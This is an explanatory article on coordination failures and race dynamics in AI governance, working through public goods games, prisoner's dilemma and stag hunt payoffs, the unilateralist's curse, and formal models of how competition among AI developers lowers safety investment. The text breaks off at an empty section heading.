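# Coordination failure and collective interests in AI governance

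## Why individually sensible choices can harm everyone

Coordination failure in AI governance occurs when the companies and states that build or regulate AI each make a defensible decision, but the decisions together produce an outcome that none of them wanted. The usual worry is that developers will do too little safety testing. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, pays for its own testing and falls behind its rivals while it tests. Many of the people the testing protects are not its customers. If every developer reasons this way, all of them may test less than each would like the industry to test. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than joint restraint or joint effort would. The analysis is much older than AI, and most of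 it can be illustrated with a four-player game.

### The public goods game

The economists Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave each member of a group of four 20 tokens, worth real money. All four decide at the same moment how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including players who put nothing in. Someone who contributes g tokens therefore ends the round with

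20 − g + 0.4 × (the total that all four contribute).

The results are easiest to see when each player gives everything or nothing.

| Number who contribute all 20 | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Two | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| One | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| None | – | 20 | 80 |

A player who stops contributing gains 12 tokens whatever the others do, ending with 44 instead of 32 if the other three all contribute and 20 instead of 8 if none of them do. But each of the other three loses 8 tokens, 24 in all, so the group as a whole loses 12. If all four players stop contributing, each ends with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they would have had if everyone had contributed. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

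Fehr and Gächter wrote the general condition as a < 1 < na, where a is the return to each player from one token and n is the number of players. The left half means that a player gains more by keeping a token than by putting it into the project. The right half means that the group gets back more than it puts in. The argument for intervention depends on both halves, and both are open to dispute in the case of AI. If a company recovers the full cost of its caution, through customers' trust or fewer lawsuits, then a exceeds 1 and companies will be careful without prompting. If further caution would do the world more harm than good, then na is below 1 and the low level of caution is not a failure.

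### Which parts of AI safety are public goods

The project in the game is a public good because nobody can keep a player from enjoying it, and one player's enjoyment does not reduce another's. Free riding means enjoying such a good while leaving others to pay for it. An externality is a gain or loss that a decision causes for people other than the one who makes it, such as the 8 tokens that each of the other players loses when one player stops contributing.

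*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) distinguishes public goods from private, club and common goods. Oil is a private good because its owner can exclude others and burning it uses it up. A satellite network is a club good because the operator can exclude people, but an additional user leaves no less for the rest. Ocean fish are a common good because it is hard to keep people from catching them and easy to deplete them. A stable climate and a low risk of world war are public goods because no one can be excluded from them and one person's benefit leaves no less for others.

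"AI safety" covers goods in several of these categories. A lower risk of catastrophe is a public good, because fewer dangerous systems make everyone safer, whether or not they contributed. Published research is close to a public good. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model: a company may use intellectual property to hold back a finding for a time, but the knowledge tends to spread. The inputs to safety work, including computing power, research money and specialists, are scarce, and a company that hires a safety researcher takes that researcher from someone else.

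Firms can also sell some of their safety work. More reliable models perform better, and customers pay for a model that does what they asked. Blomquist and colleagues put reliability among the areas tightly coupled with capability, together with technical alignment research (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend) and scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks too large or difficult for people to check unaided). They regard other work as separable from capability: tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident response procedures, and shutdown mechanisms. In the game, a firm's own return on a token spent on reliability may well exceed 1, while its return on preventing a harm that would fall mainly on strangers is probably far lower. A large safety budget is therefore weak evidence against a collective action problem. One would also need to know how much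 of the money goes to work whose benefits the company cannot keep.

The link between safety and capability also makes it harder to share safety methods. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which a method that makes a model safer may also make it more powerful, so publishing it helps rivals and, from a government's point of view, rival states. The same link allows "safety-washing", or describing capability work in the language of safety.

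Several groups have nonetheless urged governments to adopt the public-good label. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, participants in a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice declared it necessary to recognise AI safety as a public good. Blomquist and colleagues see two dangers in this. If the whole world is responsible for AI safety, the few developers and states that create most of the risk may feel less responsible for it, and companies that expect to give away their safety advances may invest less in them. The first danger seems avoidable, because calling something a public good describes who benefits from it without settling who should pay for it. Clean air is a public good, for example, and a government can still make polluting factories pay for it.

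### Group size and the commons

The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on this reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that large groups usually will not organise to pursue a common interest unless something compels or separately rewards their members, whereas many earlier political scientists had assumed that they would. Each member of a large group receives a small share of what his own effort achieves, few people notice if he does nothing, and organising everybody is expensive. Suppose each token put into the project yields 1.6 tokens, divided equally among the players. A lone player gains by contributing because he gets back the full 1.6, but a contributor gets back only 0.4 in a group of four and 0.04 in a group of forty.

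Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a good to supply it alone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might form such a group for AI safety, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly serve themselves and incidentally protect others. They add that powers acting separately may also provoke one another into racing to advance capabilities for fear of being overtaken. On Olson's account, it helps that there are few frontier developers, since each has a large stake and the others will notice what it does. But his argument that each member's share shrinks as the group grows applies to benefits that people must divide. A safety technique remains just as useful when more people use it, so for knowledge, the main problems with larger groups are that they are harder to organise and that each member's actions are easier to miss.

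Three years after Olson, the ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known illustration of the problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, in which herders share an open pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, but all the herders share the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Grass is a common good in the sense above, because what one cow eats is no longer available to another. The herders take too much, whereas players in the public goods game contribute too little, but the incentive is the same. Hardin concluded that people must either agree to rules that coerce them all or turn the commons into property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later disputed this with cases of communities that governed their own pastures and fisheries.

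### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

With two players, the public goods game becomes the prisoner's dilemma. In this example, two developers, A and B, each hold 20 tokens, and each token spent on shared safety returns 0.7 tokens to each of them. Each cell gives A's result, then B's.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B contributes | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 28, 28 | 14, 34 |
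| **A keeps** | 34, 14 | 20, 20 |

A ends up with 6 more tokens by keeping its tokens than by contributing them, whether B contributes (34 against 28) or keeps (20 against 14). Knowing B's choice in advance would not change this. Trust does not help here, because a developer that is certain its rival will cooperate still gains by not cooperating.

The stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. The table above becomes a stag hunt if the player who keeps while the other contributes receives 24 instead of 34.

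**Stag hunt**

| | B contributes | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 28, 28 | 14, 24 |
| **A keeps** | 24, 14 | 20, 20 |

Each player now does best by matching the other's choice, so the game has two equilibria, one in which both contribute and one in which both keep. Both players prefer the first, but doubt about what the other will do can stop them from reaching it. If A thinks B will contribute with probability p, A's average payoff is 14 + 14p from contributing and 20 + 4p from keeping, so A contributes only if p is above 60 per cent. Anything that raises both players' confidence above that point, such as a public announcement, an inspection or a record of keeping one's word, is enough to get both to contribute.

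Such assurance doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where someone has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 10 tokens on any player who keeps would be enough. Keeping would then yield 24 against a contributor and 10 against another keeper, and contributing would yield more in both cases. If the penalty fell only on a player who kept while the other contributed, the game would become exactly the stag hunt, and the players would still need assurance.

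Writers on AI do not always separate the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt. Blomquist and colleagues describe states that hesitate to invest in safety for fear that competitors will put the same resources into offensive capabilities or economic advantage, and they call this a prisoner's dilemma. However, fear of being left behind occurs in both games. If a state would hold back once it was sure that its competitor would, it is in a stag hunt, and inspectors may be all it needs. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes a literature review he wrote with Seth Baum, de Neufville (2021) similarly distinguishes coordination problems, such as settling on common AI platforms, where individual and collective interests mostly agree, from competitive races, where they diverge. He expects collective action to be easier in coordination problems.

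Which table fits frontier AI depends largely on the payoff from being the only developer to rush. A developer that expects the winner to take the market, and thinks the danger is small, would put that payoff at something like 34. A developer that expects a badly made system to ruin its makers along with everyone else would put it much lower. These two developers could be playing different games even if they agreed on every fact about their rivals.

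### The commitment problem

Suppose now that both developers want an agreement and have truthfully said so. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma. A is ahead, and the draft agreement has A pause its development first and B pause some months later. Each developer gets 28 tokens if both pause and 20 if neither does, so both prefer that both pause. But once A has paused, B gets 28 if it keeps its promise and 34 if it breaks it. A can work this out before signing, so it declines to pause, and each ends up with 20.

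This is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make its promise believable because it will later gain by breaking it. It differs from the doubt in the stag hunt because A may know everything about B's present intentions and still be right to refuse. B also loses, since the agreement is worth 8 tokens to it, and it would gladly give up something today for a way to bind itself later.

Such devices exist in principle. Suppose B deposits 10 tokens with a third party, which keeps them if B breaks the agreement. Breaking it then yields 24, so B will pause as promised and get the deposit back. The parties can also divide the agreement into small alternating steps, so that the gain from cheating at any one step is less than the value of the remaining steps. Both devices require verification, meaning checks by means that the other parties trust. With verification alone, A would learn for certain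 that B had cheated, but only after A had given up its lead.

Cooperation is harder when developers expect the payoffs to change. Two developers may be in a stag hunt today, with good reason to sign an agreement, but foresee that the reward for breaking it will rise from 24 to 34 once one of them nears a decisive advance. Each then has reason to doubt that an agreement that is easy to keep this year will last until it matters most, and may start preparing for a breach while both are still keeping it.

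### Sum, weakest link and best shot

So far every token has counted equally, whoever gave it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) pointed out that separate efforts can also combine in other ways, and that the severity of free riding depends on how they combine.

Under the ordinary summation rule, the amount of the good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Blomquist and colleagues give the joint development of standards for assessing AI safety as an example, since the result comes from the cumulative work of many contributors. The four-player game follows the same rule, and contributors here face the same temptation to leave the work to others.

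Under the weakest-link rule, the amount of the public good equals the smallest contribution. On a low island where each landowner builds his own stretch of dike, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. The AI counterpart is basic safety and monitoring in every jurisdiction where developers work, because an unsafe system built in any one of them can endanger the rest. Suppose each player in the four-player game receives 1.6 times the smallest contribution instead of 0.4 times the total. Four full contributors still end with 32 tokens each, but a player who withholds everything now reduces the smallest contribution to zero and ends with 20, so free riding loses 12 tokens instead of gaining 12. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall of public goods is considerably milder under this rule, and he used it to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend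 on each person doing his duty. However, when one player withholds everything, the three who contributed fully end with nothing. This makes the game a four-player stag hunt, in which a single member who cares little about the outcome can spoil it for everyone.

Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. A breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system will behave as specified, would be an example, because once one team has it, others can use it, and the second-best attempt adds little. With a payoff of 1.6 times the largest contribution, a lone player who gives 20 ends with 32, while the three who gave nothing end with 52 each. Each player therefore wants someone else to do the work. Hirshleifer found that free riding is worse under this rule than under summation. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models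 of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested all three rules on real players and reported strong confirmation of the predicted order, with the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot.

Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, is more hopeful about the best-shot case. He relies on a classification by the economist Scott Barrett, who treats asteroid defence as a good that a single effort can supply and that some country is therefore likely to supply. Wulfsohn puts the technical problem of controlling a very capable AI, taken in isolation, in the same class. A country threatened by an asteroid has so much at stake that it will pay for the whole defence itself, as in Olson's privileged group. This conflicts less with Hirshleifer's view than it seems to, because Hirshleifer was comparing the amount that volunteers supply with the amount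 that would be best for everybody, and volunteers can supply a good but still provide far less than that best amount.

Barrett's list also includes goods that exist only as long as countries refrain from doing something, such as the non-use of nuclear weapons. Wulfsohn places avoiding an AI race in this category of mutual restraint, where agreements are hard to enforce. He was writing about a future in which governments run AI development. Companies have led it instead, but the same division of the problem still applies. One laboratory can discover a safety method, but the method protects people only if every developer capable of building a dangerous system uses it, including those for whom it is slow or expensive.

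### The unilateralist's curse

People can cause collective harm even when they all care only about the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation in which several people can each take a step that affects everybody, and each acts on an independent and fallible judgment of whether the step is worth taking. If the step is in fact harmful, it will still go ahead as soon as one of them wrongly thinks otherwise. Unlike the failures above, this one requires neither a conflict between private and common interest nor doubt about what others will do.

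Suppose five developers have each built a model that is unsafe to release, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases is 41 per cent. With ten developers it is 65 per cent. In general, if each of N actors has a probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The risk grows even though no developer has become more careless, because the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

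Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the pattern with Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing they could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits and had not, but one person's decision was enough.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but AI developers' errors may not be. Companies that hire from the same pool and run similar tests will tend to make the same mistakes. If all five developers in the example made identical judgments, the chance of a wrongful release would fall back to 10 per cent, but when one happened, all five would release together.

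As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in such a position should become less willing to act alone. They can pool their evidence first, although this may be impractical, or dangerous where the information is itself the hazard. They can set a higher threshold for acting, because if nobody else has gone ahead, the others have probably seen something discouraging. Or they can hand the decision over. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), shows that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action. It recommends deferring to existing laws and customs, which people are more likely to accept.

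The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticises the principle, pointing out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support it. Their model also shows that having many independent actors helps when a step is good, since somebody will probably take it even if others are too timid. The curse works in reverse wherever each party holds a veto, as with a treaty that every signatory must ratify. If all five developers had to approve every release, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, they would block 41 per cent of safe models. If the rule were instead that three of the five must agree, and their errors were independent, the chance of releasing an unsafe model or of blocking a safe one would fall below 1 per cent.

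## Theory: how competition lowers safety

An AI developer decides how much caution to take. Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of this decision to find out when and how competition reduces caution, and what might stop it.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals, ranging from 0 (it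 does not mind who succeeds) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

The value of µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, differences in ability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by skipping precautions. If µ is 0.1, a reckless team beats any fully careful one.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and has an average payoff of 0.5. But if one team cuts its safety to 0.82 while its rival stays at 1, it wins two-thirds of the time and its average payoff rises to 0.54. The rival's best reply is 0.70, the first team's best reply to that is 0.62, and they keep undercutting each other until they approach 0.5. At that level, a further small cut of ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε. Since its average payoff is 0.5 higher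 when it wins than when it loses, this adds 0.5ε. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.5ε. The two effects cancel, so neither team gains by changing its safety level, and this is the equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent, and each team's average payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both chose full safety.

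For n teams that know nobody's capability, the same reasoning gives s = µ/(en), or full safety if µ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
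| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Extra teams add to the danger in these cases. With five teams instead of two, each is less likely to win, so it worries less about how dangerous its AI would be if it won. The effect can reverse when capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a larger field is more likely to include a strong team. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five. Lower enmity reduces the danger in every case, because a team gains less by beating a rival whose success it would find acceptable.

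Surprisingly, teams can become less safe when they know each other's capabilities. The leader then takes only as much safety as its lead allows. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes a safety level of 0.3. If it took more, the second team could overtake it with fewer precautions and still have some chance of success. Two teams that know they are level therefore take almost no precautions. Inspections might avoid this problem by reporting only whether a rival was taking the precautions it had promised, and not how capable it was. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

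The result depends on the subtraction in c − s, which means that every precaution slows a team down and gives it nothing in return except a safer AI if it wins. Some safety work, such as work on reliability, helps a team enough to make up for the lost time, and a team would do that much even in a race. Raising µ also weakens the trade-off (last row of the table). Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards technical approaches in which taking risks adds little speed.

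### Splitting an industry among more firms

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has its own capability, however many teams there are. A government deciding whether to allow a merger may care more about the effect of dividing a fixed stock of researchers and chips among more companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do. It finds that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

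They also find that each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm might as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some company leaders keep investing while they warn of disaster and ask for regulation, and they may sincerely want a rule that binds everyone.

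Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above the same critical number. With few firms, extra computing power can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of it on safety. A tax on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry.

The main assumption here is that speed and safety compete for the same resources. This set-up leaves out one way competition can slow firms down: a firm may hold back so that a rival deploys first and it can learn from the results. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the timing of deployment and finds both this distortion and the opposite one, in which the advantage of moving first causes premature deployment. It finds premature deployment more likely when the firms' technologies are closely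 correlated.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

It seems natural that a large enough danger would stop the race, since nobody wants to win a prize and die. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not, provided the danger falls equally on both rivals. In his model an AGI is worth V if it works. Deploying it costs I, it proves safe with probability π, and if it is unsafe both players lose D. In the winner-takes-all case, the two players' average payoffs are:

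- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The leader's expected payoff exceeds the follower's by πV − I, which does not depend on D. Suppose V is 100, π is one half, I is 10 and D is 200. The leader expects −60 and the follower −100, so each player would rather lead. If D doubles to 400, the payoffs fall to −160 and −200, but the difference is still 40.

Tan compares two thresholds. Players race to deploy once V exceeds I/π, which is 20 in this example, but deployment is worth its risks to the leader only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 220. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", where rational players deploy an AGI from which they expect to lose. A larger D widens the region because it raises only the upper threshold. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until V reached 420.

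Tan argues that nuclear deterrence differs from competition over AGI because a state that does not attack can expect to survive. The damage from war therefore lowers only the payoff from attacking, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. With AGI, he argues, a player that waits is still exposed to its rival's mistakes.

The danger affects the decision again if a player thinks that it and its rival differ in how careful they are. A player that puts its own chance of a safe AGI at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4 has an extra reason to go first, worth D × 0.1, or 20 in the example. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the players most afraid of catastrophe may race hardest. But a player that put its own chance at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.7 would lose its whole margin of 40 and have no reason to hurry.

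The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys at once with the same chance of disaster. Suppose instead that if both wait, neither deploys and both get 0. Each player then prefers to wait if its rival waits, because waiting yields 0 and deploying yields −60, but still prefers to deploy if its rival deploys. These are the payoffs of a stag hunt, in which D matters a great deal because a player will wait for a waiting rival only when D is large. Tan accepts part of this. He writes that the leader could put safety first if reliable monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy for a long time, but that both would be tempted to sprint as the rival came close to deployment.

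He also predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. This prediction seems too strong even in his own model. A disaster that only convinced the players that D was large would change nothing, but one that cut their estimate of π from 0.5 to 0.05 would raise the lower threshold from 20 to 200, well above the 100 that the AGI is worth.

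Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs directly. The first is a liability that falls only on the player who deploys, backed by capital that companies would post in advance. The liability would have to reach 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, to close the suicide region completely. Tan admits that nobody could post that much, though a smaller sum would still narrow the region. The second is a guaranteed share of the prize for the loser, and in the example 48 per cent would be enough.

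### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

In these models, safety suffers because each developer bears only part of the danger it creates and wants to beat the others to the prize. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much each of these two factors contributes. Three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning by 2.5.

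Gan asks how much danger a month's delay would have to remove before a lab accepted it. He measures this in units of cumulative hazard, and the answer has three parts:

| Reason to refuse a month's delay | Hazard reduction required |
|---|---|
| Discounting: the lab gets its reward a month later | 0.25% |
| Externality: the lab bears only a third of the danger that its speed adds | 0.50% |
| Contest: the lab's odds of winning the prize fall | 7.5% |
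| Total | about 8.3% |

A rule setting the same research share for all the labs would leave their relative positions unchanged and take into account the danger to all of them, so only the 0.25 per cent would remain. The racing labs require 33 times as much. They put 50 per cent of their computing power into research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs as a group, they would put in 0.06 per cent, take 69 months and run a 6 per cent risk. Even this rule is not necessarily best for society, because Gan leaves out customers' gains and the losses a catastrophe would impose on everyone else.

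The contest's share of the gap between the labs' risk and the risk under the common rule depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. If each lab first has to bear all the danger that its own research adds, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the forces amplify each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to the prize. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. If the danger at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, that average drops to 44 per cent, and the externality accounts for the larger part.

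Gan calculated the 7.5 per cent from an assumption that racing labs would use half their computing power for research. Discounting and the externality could not explain so high a share, so he set the strength of the contest to make up the difference. With a contest half as strong, the labs would put 8 per cent of their computing power into research and the risk would be 49 per cent. In the model, delay makes AI safer only because labs learn about safety while they wait. If they learned nothing, waiting would only lengthen their exposure to dangerous systems, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

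Gan's results complicate two of the findings about market structure. The risk rises from 53 per cent with two labs to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four, in line with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. But if every new lab brings its own fixed amount of danger, each lab may do less research as the number grows, although the total risk still rose in all the cases Gan calculated. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution, as UChicago Harris reports. In Gan's model, when one lab cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, rivals slow theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. If one lab cuts back only slightly, rivals may even speed up when the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab would keep anyway.

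Open publication works as well as the common rule if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research advances the frontier for all of them. Gan calls this an ideal. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 with safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. Each lab would still require 8.3 per cent before it accepted a month's delay, so he concludes that the accord will not slow the race. It could still reduce the danger. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs would respond by raising research to 75 per cent of their computing power, and the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. Under a common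 rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4 per cent. This calculation assumes that audits change safety effort but not the reward for speed. An auditor who could delay a launch would also affect speed, and Gan says that the model does not measure how well such oversight works.

Each lab in the model also keeps the same research share throughout. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let firms react to each other's progress, and they examine when firms would pace themselves voluntarily.

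### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether rivals could agree to slow down depends on which of the two games they are playing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, shows that one model can produce either game. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

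With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.3, the average payoffs are:

| | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates: the faster country | 66 | 46 |
| One accelerates: the slower country | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When c is 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, it does better by matching the other, so the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. The dividing line is (0.5 − x)(A − B), the extra reward a country can expect from accelerating alone, which is 16 here. Their paper's title names only one of the two games, but which one applies depends on c. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if both countries believe that c exceeds that extra reward.

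The table also shows where Tan disagrees with Abraham and colleagues. If the other country is accelerating, a country gains 16 by accelerating too, whether c is 10 or 30. It will bear c in any case, so c cancels out, as Tan argues. If the other country is keeping to the baseline, a country bears c only if it accelerates, so c can deter it. Tan says that his model describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is the default, whereas Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before the race starts. But restraint may still be possible after a race has started if both sides can slow down together and check that the other has done so. The disagreement is therefore largely about verification, which Abraham and colleagues regard as necessary for cooperation.

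In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose again each round, with some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Even with the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma column, restraint can last if the baseline pace earns more in the meantime. When the chance of AGI is 10 per cent a round, a country that sticks with the baseline needs to earn 0.67 more per round than it would by accelerating. At 50 per cent it needs 6 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Going slower may not earn more at all, since faster developers may have better products to sell.

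*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted online in 2026, argues that the race is a stag hunt. In its model, each side gains W if it wins with an AI it controls, loses W if its rival does, and loses D if the winner, whichever side that is, loses control of its AI. Let q be the probability of losing control. If the other side pauses, pausing too is worth 0, while building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD on average. Building alone is therefore better only if q is below W/(W + D). Someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good should prefer a mutual pause once q passes 10 per cent. If the two are equally large, the threshold is 50 per cent. The essay notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the probability at 10 per cent or more.

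The essay replies to writers who consider an agreement hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that governments that understood the danger would also understand that a country that fell months behind might never catch up, so any arms control would be unstable. Hunter Ash added that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but building an uncontrollable AI is the same act as using it, so a side that kept its promise could not retaliate. The essay answers that the fear of losing cannot turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma, because the size of the loss does not affect what a side should do if its rival pauses.

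That is correct, but Ash's worry still matters because it affects how much each side must trust the other before pausing. If q is 20 per cent and D is nine times W, a side should pause if it is at least 44 per cent sure that the other will. That threshold rises to 62 per cent if losing is three times as bad as winning is good. A government that dreads defeat may therefore be in a stag hunt and still refuse to pause until it has very good inspections.

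The value of winning can also be much larger than the essay's examples suggest. A commenter pointed out that an individual leader might expect a successful AI to save him from ageing and death, which would raise the dividing line towards 50 per cent or beyond. If winning would benefit each side more than losing would harm it, both may prefer racing to a mutual pause when q is very low. They then have no collective action problem with each other, although people outside the race may still bear the risk.

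On this evidence, the stag hunt is at least as plausible as the prisoner's dilemma for decision-makers who take the risk of a catastrophe seriously and expect that they would suffer from it themselves. It is less plausible for those who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 or 2 per cent. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks and rewards alike, and they list differing perceptions as something future work should model.

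### From conditions to magnitudes

Researchers can use models like these to identify what a policy would have to change. In most of them, competition does more damage when a lead is worth more and when precautions take more time. The models are much weaker at predicting how large the damage would be. Armstrong and colleagues offer no estimate of µ or e, and Gan describes his figures as a scenario. He took the 75 per cent risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His calibration fails below a risk of about 12 per cent, because no strength of contest would then make labs devote half their computing power to research. He cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but points out that the risk of a takeoff at full speed should be higher than such general estimates.

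The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that a company can lose customers by being cautious. It also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, and that evidence on their long-run effectiveness is so far limited. Theoretical models can help explain why a company would be tempted to drop such measures, but finding out how often this happens requires studying how real people and companies behave.

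## Theory: when rivals restrain themselves

Real companies can slow down and see whether their rivals follow, but in the one-shot race models a developer chooses its level of caution only once. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and ask why coordination is so hard if rivals feel this way. In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

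### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

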